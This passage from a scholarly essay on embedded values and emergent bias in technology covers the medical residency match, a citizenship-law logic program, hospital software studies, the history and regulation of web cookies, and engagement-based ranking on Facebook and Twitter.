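Friedman and Nissenbaum use an example from Roth to show how the algorithm could fail a couple. The couple's first choice is a particular pair of jobs in Boston, and their second is a particular pair in New York. The algorithm gives the leading member their Boston job, but someone else gets the partner's, so the partner ends up in a poor job nearby. The couple would now rather be in New York. The two New York hospitals may also prefer them to the doctors they got, but the algorithm never tries the move because the leading member already has a first choice. Single students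 did not face this problem, since the value of a job to them did not depend on where the algorithm sent someone else.

When the organisers designed the match, the vast majority of medical graduates were men and few doctors were married to each other, so a rule that ignored couples harmed hardly anyone. As more women entered medicine in the 1970s, the same rule began to disadvantage a growing group. Friedman and Nissenbaum therefore classify this bias as emergent. It would be harsh to blame the designers of 1951 for it, but the administrators who ran the match in the late 1970s could see that couples were applying.

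From 1983, couples could submit lists of paired jobs. This helped, but it created a mathematical problem that single applicants do not cause. Suppose North Hospital and South Hospital each have one job. Carla and Dan will work only if Carla gets the job at North and Dan gets the one at South. Ed, who is single, prefers North but would accept South. North prefers Carla to Ed, and South prefers Ed to Dan.

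- If Carla and Dan take the two jobs, Ed and South would both rather have each other.
- If Ed takes the job at South, the couple withdraw and North is empty, so Ed and North would both gain if he moved there.
- If Ed takes the job at North, South is empty, and both hospitals and the couple would prefer to bring the couple back.

Designers of a match that accommodates couples cannot guarantee a stable result, as they could if everyone applied individually, because some sets of preferences allow none. In practice the loss has been slight. Roth and Peranson reported in 1997 that the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) had found a stable result every year since at least the mid-1970s.

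Couples are now a routine part of the match. According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 1,258 couples took part that year in a match with 44,344 positions. Their match rate was 93.0 per cent, close to the 93.5 per cent for final-year MD students at American schools. This suggests that applying as a couple no longer carries a large risk of ending up without a job. It does not show that couples get jobs they like as much as single applicants do. Couples who expect difficulty may also protect themselves by ranking more pairs of jobs.

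The third charge came from rural hospitals, which got fewer of the students they wanted and often had unfilled places. Friedman and Nissenbaum reject it, arguing that the disparity is systematic but not unfair because most students reasonably prefer cities and the training that large urban hospitals offer. They add that rural hospitals would do about as badly if the students alone decided.

A theorem shows that in a market without couples or linked jobs, every stable result leaves the same positions empty, whoever makes the offers. A rural hospital with an unfilled place could therefore gain nothing from a different stable algorithm. It would get more doctors only if the organisers assigned some against their wishes, or if somebody made the job more attractive with better pay or training.

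Changing who makes the offers in the match helps only a few students. Letting couples rank pairs of jobs removes a disadvantage that the old list format imposed on them. No stable algorithm does much for rural hospitals, which is a good reason to look for the cause of their shortage outside the algorithm. That finding concerns fairness to hospitals, but patients in the countryside, who submit no lists, still have fewer doctors. The match as a whole produces that harm even if its algorithm is not biased.

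### A citizenship law written as a program

In the case of the couples, the population changed while the rules stayed the same. Friedman and Nissenbaum's other main example, the British Nationality Act program, could go wrong in the same way if its users or the law changed. Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London described it in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They translated the 1981 Act, which determines who is a British citizen, into rules a computer could apply. Under one rule, a person is a citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and, at the time of her birth, one of her parents was a citizen or settled there.

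The program copied whatever was unfair in the Act. Under the Act's original definition, a woman was the parent of all her children, but a man was the parent only of his legitimate ones. A child born abroad to an unmarried couple therefore had a British parent in law if only the mother was British, but not if only the father was. This is preexisting bias, and the programmers could not have removed it without misstating the law.

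The emergent bias would depend on who used the program. An experienced immigration lawyer knows that courts interpret the Act and that their decisions can open other lines of argument, so she could use the program to check the statute and rely on her own knowledge for the rest. A volunteer at an advice bureau might not know this. If the program classed a client as ineligible, he might advise her to give up, even though a lawyer would have found a case to argue.

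Time could have a similar effect even in a lawyer's office. As courts decide new cases, a program that nobody updates omits more and more of the arguments that succeed. Parliament can also change the rules, as it did for children born to unmarried British fathers from July 2006. A program that still followed the 1981 text would turn some of those children away, a result that was unfair but legally correct before the change and would now be a legal error.

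Friedman and Nissenbaum acknowledge that Sergot and colleagues wrote the program to find out whether logic could express legislation, not to advise immigrants. They describe what would probably happen if others used it for advice, and they report no actual client whom it harmed. The example explains a mechanism well but doesn't show how often it operates. Technologies that researchers have observed in several places are more useful for judging that.

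### The same scanner in two hospitals

If the setting contributes to a technology's values, identical machines should have different effects in different places. The sociologist Stephen Barley tested this in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986). Two community hospitals in Massachusetts, which he called Urban and Suburban, began using the same model of CT scanner at almost the same time in 1982. Barley observed their radiology departments before and after the scanners arrived.

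Radiologists are doctors who interpret images, while technologists operate the machines and had traditionally followed the radiologists' instructions. The scanner disrupted this arrangement because many radiologists were also unfamiliar with its images and controls. At Suburban, the technologists who ran it had experience with such machines. They sometimes knew more about the scans than the radiologists, whom they had to teach tactfully, and they soon made most routine decisions themselves. At Urban, the technologists were new to the work. Radiologists gave them detailed orders, reversed those orders and at times took over the controls, which left the technologists less confident and more dependent.

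Both departments became less centralised, but Urban remained much more centralised than Suburban. Technologists' autonomy therefore depended both on the scanner and on how knowledge was spread among the staff when the scanner arrived. The shift in both departments is some evidence of the scanner's own effect, and the gap between the hospitals indicates how much depended on other factors. With only two hospitals, Barley could not rule out that other differences, such as the personalities of a few radiologists, explain part of the gap. He has strong evidence of how the gap developed because he recorded the conversations through which it grew.

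Wanda Orlikowski made a similar comparison of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents, in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000). Notes looked like a tool for cooperation, and people at Iris, the company that developed it, used it that way. At a large consulting firm that Orlikowski called Alpha, most consultants used it for little more than e-mail and moving files. They competed for promotion and had to account for their hours, so they had little reason to share their expertise or spend unpaid time learning the program. Alpha's technical support staff did not compete in this way, and they used Notes to solve problems together.

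The comparison inside Alpha is especially valuable because the two groups had the same employer as well as the same software. It suggests that incentives mattered more than the firm's general culture or the quality of the software. But the groups also did different kinds of work, and technicians may have found Notes easier to learn.

At a third company, which Orlikowski called Zeta, customer support staff recorded each call and searched for earlier solutions in an application that Zeta had built on Notes, so the product was not quite the same as at the other companies. Notes was a general-purpose tool that left much of the design to customers, whereas a CT scanner arrives nearly complete. Sites are therefore bound to differ more with software like Notes, and some of those differences are in design rather than in use.

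### Order entry in Pittsburgh and Seattle

The stakes were higher in two children's hospitals that bought computerized order entry software from the same vendor. Doctors use this software to type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper. Hospitals buy it largely for safety, because it eliminates illegible handwriting and can warn of a dangerous dose.

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced its computerized order entry system hospital-wide over six days in October 2002. Yong Han and colleagues described the result in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2005). The children's hospital in Seattle introduced order entry a little over a year after Pittsburgh, and Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues reported on its intensive care unit in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*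 (2006).

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 children admitted to intensive care |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 |
| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% |
| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% |

In Pittsburgh the death rate more than doubled. After adjusting for how ill the children were, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). In Seattle the rate fell slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

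Han and colleagues identified ways the change might have delayed treatment. Previously, when an ambulance crew called ahead about a critically ill child, staff could order and prepare drugs before the child arrived. With the new system, they could not enter orders until the hospital had registered the patient. Entering an order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds and kept a doctor at a screen, away from the bedside. At the same time, the hospital had moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer fetch them from a nearby cupboard.

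Seattle's team had prepared more thoroughly for intensive care. They had built sets of standard orders that a doctor could select together, which saves time when a child is deteriorating. Del Beccaro and colleagues concluded that careful design, preparation and support could avoid the harm reported in Pittsburgh.

### What before-and-after comparisons can miss

Neither hospital had a comparison group that kept using paper, so other changes at the same time, such as Pittsburgh's move to a central pharmacy, could have affected the death rates. The season could also have affected them, because the five months after the introduction fell mostly in autumn and winter, when respiratory infections are common, while the 13 months before covered a whole year. Adjusting for the severity of illness addresses part of this problem, but not crowded wards or tired staff.

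The study also covered only five months after the change, while staff were still learning the system, so it may have measured the harm from a rushed introduction rather than the lasting effect of the software. Pittsburgh's rate before the change was based on only 39 deaths, and an unusually good year would have made any later period look worse. A threefold increase in the odds is too large to attribute to chance alone, but it is not a reliable estimate of the program's effect.

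The Seattle result has the opposite weakness. Intensive care may have been improving for other reasons, which could have hidden some harm from order entry. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 45 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase, so the result is consistent with a moderate rise in deaths, but a rise as large as Pittsburgh's is very unlikely in that unit.

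The two studies also covered different children. The closest comparison group is the 284 Seattle patients who came from other hospitals, whose mortality fell from 9.6 to 6.3 per cent. This weakens the case that order entry is always dangerous for transferred children, but the figures rest on only about two dozen deaths. A stronger study would introduce the system earlier in some units or hospitals than in others and track monthly death rates in all of them.

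With these reservations, the difference between the cities suggests that the product had a feature that became dangerous in certain conditions. If the product alone were to blame, Seattle should have seen a similar problem, and if Pittsburgh's staff and organisation alone were to blame, the software's arrival should have made no difference. A system that accepts no orders before a patient is registered is a minor nuisance in a clinic where patients book weeks ahead, but a serious problem in a hospital that receives critically ill children by ambulance and has taken the emergency drugs off the ward.

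When software and its setting cause harm only in combination, investigators cannot divide the harm between them, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length. They can still ask what would have happened if one cause had been different, which lets them attribute a tendency to the software without claiming that it will have the same effect in every setting.

This result fits the accounts of Brey and Klenk better than the view that values come either from the device or from its users. Death was not a regular consequence of order entry across its central uses, so by Brey's test the Pittsburgh figures do not show that death is an embedded disvalue of such systems in general. Delay in an emergency could be an embedded disvalue of the version that blocked early orders. On the affordance account, the hospital's circumstances determine how much that version matters.

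The comparison also makes design and use harder to separate. Hospitals with the same vendor's software had different programs on the screen, because each chose its own settings and wrote its own order sets. To the vendor, Seattle's order sets were part of the setting of use, but to a doctor on the ward they were part of the software. The people who wrote them were therefore also designers, even if they had never met anyone from the vendor.

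## Web cookies: from remembering a visitor to tracking one

A web cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the browser later. Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, designed it in 1994 so that online shops could remember their visitors, and he tried to prevent anyone from using it to follow people from site to site. Within about two years, advertising companies were using it to do this without altering the cookie or breaking its rules. Like the hospital staff who wrote their own order sets, they had built their own system on a general tool.

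### One cookie for each site

Browsers request pages from web servers using a protocol called HTTP. HTTP is stateless, which means that a server treats every request as if it were the first. As David Kristol explains in *HTTP Cookies* (2001), this made browsers and servers easier to build but online shops harder, because the server could not recognise a customer who put a book in her basket and then clicked through to the next page. Programmers could write the basket's contents into the page's address, but then pressing the Back button emptied the basket. They could also identify customers by IP address, but many people might share one, and home users often got a new one each time they dialled in.

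A cookie is a short text that lets a server recognise a returning browser. The server attaches it to a reply, and the browser saves it and sends it back unchanged with every later request to that server. The text may be only a number, such as 4711, under which an online shop stores the customer's basket in its own database. The server can also set an expiry date for the cookie.

Montulli considered a simpler design in which each browser would show the same unique number to every site. A bookshop and a clinic that both saw browser 4711 could then have compared their records. With a separate cookie for each site, the bookshop might know the browser as 4711 and the clinic as 9035, and neither could work out the other's number from its own. "We didn't want cookies to be used as a general tracking mechanism," he said in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2001). He later told Kihn (2019) that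 the web's early developers distrusted government and wanted sites to remember people without tracking them.

Montulli said this after cookies had become notorious, when he had reason to stress his good intentions, and his original specification does not contain the word "privacy". But in an early message to a public mailing list, Montulli (1995) argued that separate cookies for separate programs on a server gave "a higher degree of privacy".

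Montulli was replying to rival ideas, and another of his messages (1995) quotes one from the web developer Brian Behlendorf. Behlendorf proposed that the browser send sites a random string and replace it whenever the user restarted the browser. Every site would apparently have seen the same string, but it could have linked a user's visits only within one session. A cookie is confined to one site but can last for years. Which design protects privacy better depends on whether anyone finds a way to use one cookie on many sites.

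### How one company follows a browser

A web page can include pictures and programs from other servers. Suppose a company called Adco supplies advertisements to a newspaper, a site about diabetes and a shoe shop.

1. A woman opens the newspaper's page, which contains an instruction to load a picture from Adco.
2. Her browser requests the picture from Adco. The request normally includes the address of the page she is reading.
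3. Adco sends the picture together with a cookie containing the number 4711.
4. The next day she opens the diabetes site, which also carries a picture from Adco. Her browser requests it and returns the cookie.
5. Adco records both addresses under 4711, and adds the shoe shop when she goes there.

Adco's cookie is a third-party cookie, meaning it comes from a server that doesn't belong to the site the person chose to visit. The newspaper and Adco cannot read each other's cookies, so Montulli's rule holds at every step. He had overlooked that one server can supply part of the content on thousands of sites. For Adco, the number 4711 works much like the single browser number he had rejected.

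The list does not have to include the woman's name, but Adco can add it if she registers with a site that passes it on. Some companies already have the name. Coastal Carolina University gives the example of Facebook's "like" button, which many other sites load from Facebook's servers. Each time the button loads, the browser sends back any cookie Facebook has set, and Facebook can link that cookie to the person who previously signed in.

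Three things make tracking across sites possible. First, browsers are designed to return cookies with requests for pictures as well as pages, without telling the user. Second, web authors were already building pages from other people's material before cookies existed. Third, as Educated Guesswork points out, most sites are too small to sell their own advertising, so they use networks, and each network ends up on many sites. If every site used a different supplier, each supplier could use its cookies to track visitors on only one site.

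Montulli emphasises the third cause, and told Kihn, with a wink, that tracking takes a "conspiracy" of many websites. But a newspaper can join just by pasting a line of code into its pages, and may not understand what it has joined. It can even lose advertising revenue as a result. Layman's Guide to Computing, a newsletter, explains that advertisers could use cookies to find a publisher's readers again on other sites, where ad space was cheaper.

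This form of tracking needs all three, so removing any one would stop it. But millions of pages rely on embedded maps, videos and payment forms, and nobody controls the advertising market. A few companies make nearly all the browsers and can change them with an update, which is a good reason to fix the problem there, regardless of who is to blame.

### A standard that browser makers ignored

Engineers proposed that repair early. In 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, formed a group to standardise cookies. Kristol led it and Montulli was a member. That December another participant, the Dutch computer scientist Koen Holtman, warned that companies could agree to use cookies across a network of sites. "Someone is bound to try this trick," he wrote, and companies were already planning to do so.

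By February 1996 the group regarded third-party cookies as a considerable threat to privacy. A person who opens a newspaper's site might expect a cookie from the newspaper but has no reason to expect one from a company she has never heard of. The standard, published in February 1997 under the names of Kristol and Montulli, therefore required browser makers either to refuse third-party cookies altogether or to let users accept them through a setting that was off by default.

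The advertising networks protested that this would destroy their business. Kristol replied that it threatened only one business model, because a network can send an advertisement without knowing the reader's past activity. For example, it could still show running shoes beside an article about running. He was right that advertising would survive, but the networks stood to lose money because they could charge more for targeted advertisements.

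Neither Netscape nor Microsoft adopted the recommended default, and the task force had no power to make them. Netscape had added a setting to refuse third-party cookies in 1996 but left it off by default. According to Kihn, Montulli made that decision by himself.

Montulli has defended the result by arguing that if browsers blocked cookies, advertisers would turn to methods that users cannot see or control, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its settings and response times. This argument has some force, because people can at least delete a cookie, but few people can control something they do not know about. In a study that Kristol cites, users rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in more than a billion page views. The advertisers resisted even a change of default, which suggests that they did not expect many people to switch tracking on.

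Montulli's other argument is that only a large and very public company could exploit third-party cookies, and such a company cannot risk a scandal. The case of the advertising network DoubleClick seemed to support this. In 1999 it announced that it had bought Abacus Direct, which held records on 88 million catalogue shoppers, and that it planned to combine some of those records with its online data. It dropped the plan after a public outcry and a federal inquiry, but it kept tracking users. In 2019 Kihn described the industry as a labyrinth of advertising servers, data brokers and analytics firms, most of which the public could not name.

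### What consent would require

Researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton asked whether users had meaningfully agreed to cookies. In a Harris poll from 2000, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to get their consent before collecting personal information. The US Federal Trade Commission found that 59 per cent of the sites that collected personal information neither told users nor asked for their consent.

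Drawing partly on the rules for medical research, Friedman and colleagues set out five criteria for informed consent online:

- *Disclosure*: the person gets accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- *Comprehension*: she interprets that information correctly.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody controls or coerces her.
- *Competence*: she has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to decide.
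- *Agreement*: she has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

Millett, Friedman and Felten, in *Cookies and web browser design*, applied the criteria to successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years from 1995. They found that cookies had become more visible and that users had more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still gave users little information about how a cookie might help or harm them, and Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. In 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted all cookies by default without showing them to the user.

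The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and others in green. Users could click a cookie to learn about it or manage it. This was an early demonstration of value sensitive design, and the team tested it during development. Such tests can improve a design, but they do not show whether people would still look at the sidebar after a month.

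A slide from the University of Washington's *Some Conclusions from Our Work* acknowledges that the browser could no longer provide some remedies. For example, a browser can show which company set a cookie, but it cannot check what that company does with the resulting records.

While testing the redesign, the researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. They warned that people who face too many requests may become numb to them and accept or decline by rote.

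### The banner as a new source of harm

European lawmakers tried to give people a real choice about cookies. A 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive required sites to get consent for most cookies, and from 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a stricter standard for what counts as consent. Because each site had to get consent itself, each put up its own banner, and people had to answer the same question on site after site.

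People click whatever clears a cookie banner fastest, so their consent is "anything but informed", according to a column in Communications of the ACM from a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies these banners. Legislators did not intend this, but the law has got people into the habit of agreeing without reading and has given companies a record of their agreement.

Field experiments show how much visitors' consent to tracking depends on the design of the banner. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice at the lower left of the screen, and more of them accepted tracking when the choice was yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would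 agree to third-party cookies if sites asked about each purpose and left every box unticked.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested common consent banner designs on 40 people. Moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The exact figures are uncertain with so few participants, but layout should hardly matter if clicks expressed settled preferences. The researchers also examined 680 British websites that used the most popular banner software and found that only 11.8 per cent met the minimum requirements they had derived from European law.

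The habit of clicking through consent requests has two sources. Lawmakers caused the large number of requests, but did not intend to make consent meaningless. Some companies took advantage of the number of requests by hiding the refusal button, and probably not all of them did so innocently.

Better banners can help somewhat. In *Okay, whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one of 12 banners during a shopping task on a mock website. The design that best met the researchers' objectives covered the page until the person chose, displayed the options directly, and included a button for changing the decision later. Biselli, Utz and Reuter (2024) tested explanations adapted to each person's knowledge of privacy in an online experiment with 157 people. But a banner that blocks the page gets attention partly by interrupting, and showing it to participants once doesn't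 reveal how they would treat their fiftieth banner that week. The number of banners matters at least as much as their quality under the criterion of minimal distraction.

### Chrome keeps the old default

Some browser makers eventually did what the 1997 standard had recommended. According to GRC, Apple's Safari was for a time the only browser that blocked third-party cookies by default. Firefox began doing so in September 2019, and Safari tightened its blocking in 2020. Both still allow some third-party cookies, because blocking them all would break certain payment systems and shared logins (Buytaert, 2024, *Goodbye third-party cookies*).

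Chrome, the most widely used browser, belongs to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and has owned DoubleClick since 2008. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from 2022 and develop replacements, called Privacy Sandbox. The first replacement sorted people into groups by their browsing, and Google dropped it after complaints that it would worsen discrimination. Fortune (2024) also reports that Britain's competition authority, the CMA, judged Google's plans anticompetitive. Rival advertising companies depended on third-party cookies, whereas Google could learn a great deal from its own search engine and video site. Removing the cookies, though meant to protect privacy, could therefore have strengthened Google, the largest advertising company.

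Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome several times and abandoned the plan in July 2024. In April 2025, Anthony Chavez announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025) that Chrome would not show users a new prompt about these cookies, citing disagreement among publishers, advertisers, developers and regulators. That October, Chavez's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025) announced that Google would retire ten of the replacement technologies because of low adoption. Google had turned off third-party cookies for 1 per cent of users as a test, and it said in its *PSA* that it would turn them back on. In October 2026, Chrome still left the choice to a user setting (Schindler, *Chrome Introduces New Privacy Settings*, 2026).

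One surviving technology comes close to what Montulli wanted. *Explaining CHIPS* (Rijo, 2026) describes partitioned cookies, which the browser files under both the company that set them and the site in the address bar. Adco would then have one number for the woman at the newspaper and an unrelated one for her at the diabetes site. However, the browser partitions a cookie only if the company that sets it requests this, and a company that wants to track people will not do so while the browser still accepts ordinary third-party cookies.

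### Europe tries to repair the repair

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce the number of cookie banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A person would set her choices once in her browser, and websites would have to obey the signal. She could still consent to a particular site or purpose. According to PPC Land, websites would have had 24 months to comply, and the makers of all but the smaller browsers would have had 48 months to add the signal. Critics quoted by Euronews (2026) objected that the system might create new gatekeepers and make advertising more expensive for European businesses. The worry about gatekeepers is reasonable, because browser makers would decide how to present the choices.

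The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved to delete the signal in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that this followed intensive lobbying, and the privacy group noyb has pointed to a paper that Google circulated against the provision. The timing suggests influence but cannot prove it, since governments also had their own objections. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* that 19 organisations asked the EU in September to restore the signal.

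The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October without it. As Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, sites would no longer need consent for six purposes, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements matched only to the page's content. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. A person who regularly used 50 sites and refused every time could still face 150 requests a year, and might face more if she deleted her cookies, because sites usually record a refusal in a cookie. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that.

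### When tracking stopped being unintended

The advertising networks intended tracking from the start, because they were selling the ability to recognise the same browser on many sites. Montulli did not intend it and, by his own account, did not foresee it in 1994. He called it "a problem that I missed". Holtman warned of it in December 1995, so when Montulli left third-party cookies on in 1996, he was accepting a side effect that he disliked but foresaw. If designers have a duty to redesign a system that keeps producing a harm, as van de Poel argues, Netscape's duty began about then, and turning third-party cookies off by default would have done much to fulfil it.

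Google's position is different because it both makes the browser and sells the advertising. Chavez presented the decision to keep third-party cookies as a response to disagreement in the industry, and the competition authority's objections were real. But where Google's own advertising business uses these cookies to recognise people, Google intends the tracking, because it is a means of earning revenue.

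Someone who clicks "accept" to read an article mostly intends to get rid of the banner. The law treats the click as agreement to tracking, which is at best a side effect the person dimly foresees. European lawmakers could fairly call that outcome unintended in 2009. But the governments that removed the browser signal in 2026 already had the Commission's proposal for reducing such clicks.

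## Systems that learn from data and from their users

A browser handles cookies according to rules that programmers wrote, so anyone can look up why it sent a cookie to an advertiser. Programmers who build a system that learns don't write most of its rules. They choose an objective, which is a score for the system to maximize, and give it examples or users to learn from. A training program then adjusts the system's internal settings, which may number in the billions, until the score is high. The designers can see the score, but they have no written rules that explain how the system reaches it.

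*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on intricate handwritten rules, with later programs that mastered Go by trying moves and revising their play to earn a higher numerical reward. Programs that learn this way can succeed or fail in ways that surprise their designers. It can also be hard to explain their choices afterwards.

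The hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need also learned from data, but a hospital could have examined it before using it. A system that keeps learning from its users may pass a test and fail the same test months later. One way this can happen is that the system *disembodies* a value. Van de Poel uses this term for a system that once embodied a value but has adapted itself until it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances.

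Suppose a company designs a mathematics tutor for children and lets the program adjust its exercises to keep them practising. At first the children practise more and learn more. But children tend to stop when an exercise is hard, so the program gradually sets fewer hard ones, and after some months the children practise a great deal and learn little. A check for faults could miss this problem, because the program is adapting as its designers planned and the figure they monitor, minutes of practice, keeps rising.

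According to van de Poel, a system embodies only the values that its designers succeeded in building into it. He adds that a machine designed to learn values from its surroundings embodies none at the start, and may learn disvalues as well as values.

### From clicks to rankings to posts

Most large social media platforms order the posts in each user's feed by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will do something with a post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted the chance of ten such actions, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

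A simple version of such a program multiplies the predicted number of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × likes) + (weight of a reaction × reactions) + (weight of a comment × comments)

The table below applies weights that Facebook used internally from 2018: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. The posts and other figures are invented to show what 1,000 viewers might do.

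| Post | Likes | Reactions | Comments | Score | Viewers who say they want more posts like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 300 | 40 | 5 | 650 | 80% |
| A notice about new bus times | 100 | 10 | 2 | 210 | 55% |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 60 | 80 | 40 | 1,660 | 25% |

The program ranks the insult first, the photo second and the notice last, while viewers say they want the photo first, the notice second and the insult last. If the program counted only likes, its ranking would match theirs. Nobody programmed it to favour insults, but it gives a furious comment as many points as a kind one, and comments account for 1,200 of the insult's 1,660 points.

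The ranking then changes what people write. A party's press officer who posts one notice and one insult will see that the insult reaches far more readers, and may post two insults the following week. The program then has more insults to choose from and more records of replies to them. The feed can become angrier without anyone intending it, since the press officer wants readers, the platform's owners want activity, and the readers reply because something annoyed them.

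Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Platforms rely on revealed preferences largely because they have more data about them. Every visit produces clicks, whereas few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Stated preferences are not necessarily truer, since someone may tell a survey that he wants more foreign news and then never open any. But a platform that measures only clicks cannot detect a difference between the two, even one as large as the table shows.

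### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) said the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Axios (2018) reported that Facebook would also judge its own success by people's engagement with posts, such as comments, instead of the time they spent.

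The company had a second, less publicised motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company called its new formula "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It gave the points in the table above, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers.

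Facebook got some of the results it hoped for. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as substantial, they would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content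 or underperform".

Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works".

Peretti and the parties all had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and parties that had turned nasty would rather blame the formula than themselves. Facebook's own data scientists are more credible because they had no such motive. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. The formula therefore probably spread more of this material, though the finding alone is not enough to tell how much more of it people saw.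 Facebook said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This is a defence against the charge that the formula divided the country, but not against the narrower charge that it made the feed angrier.

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist suggested addressing these problems by limiting the spread of posts that reached people with no connection to the original author. A year later, Facebook reduced the weight of expected reshares and comments for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She later reported that the company would not do so "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on political posts.

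Stepanov's report shows how a company can end up pursuing a proxy instead of the value it was meant to measure. Facebook had introduced MSI to bring people closer together. By 2020 its staff were telling managers that the formula rewarded outrage, but any fix still had to leave the MSI figure almost as high. The anger was unintended and perhaps unforeseen in 2018, but two years later the company knew about it and was weighing it against engagement.

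It is less clear whether the feed disembodied the value of connection or never embodied it. Peretti thought the formula had never rewarded meaningful interactions, which would make the feed like the badly designed pacemaker. But the reports from Poland and Spain suggest that the results got worse as publishers and political parties learned what the formula rewarded. In that case people did most of the adapting, and van de Poel's definition, which refers to a machine that adapts itself, fits the whole sociotechnical system better than the ranking program alone.

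### An audit of Twitter

Angry posts may do well on a platform because its ranking promotes them or because users follow angry people. Milli and colleagues designed a study to separate these causes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in mixed order, without being told which set each came from.

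The researchers reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The tweets selected by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the selected tweets, people felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

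Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they very slightly preferred the ranking's choices to the most recent tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking on. For political tweets, then, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted, as in the table of invented posts.

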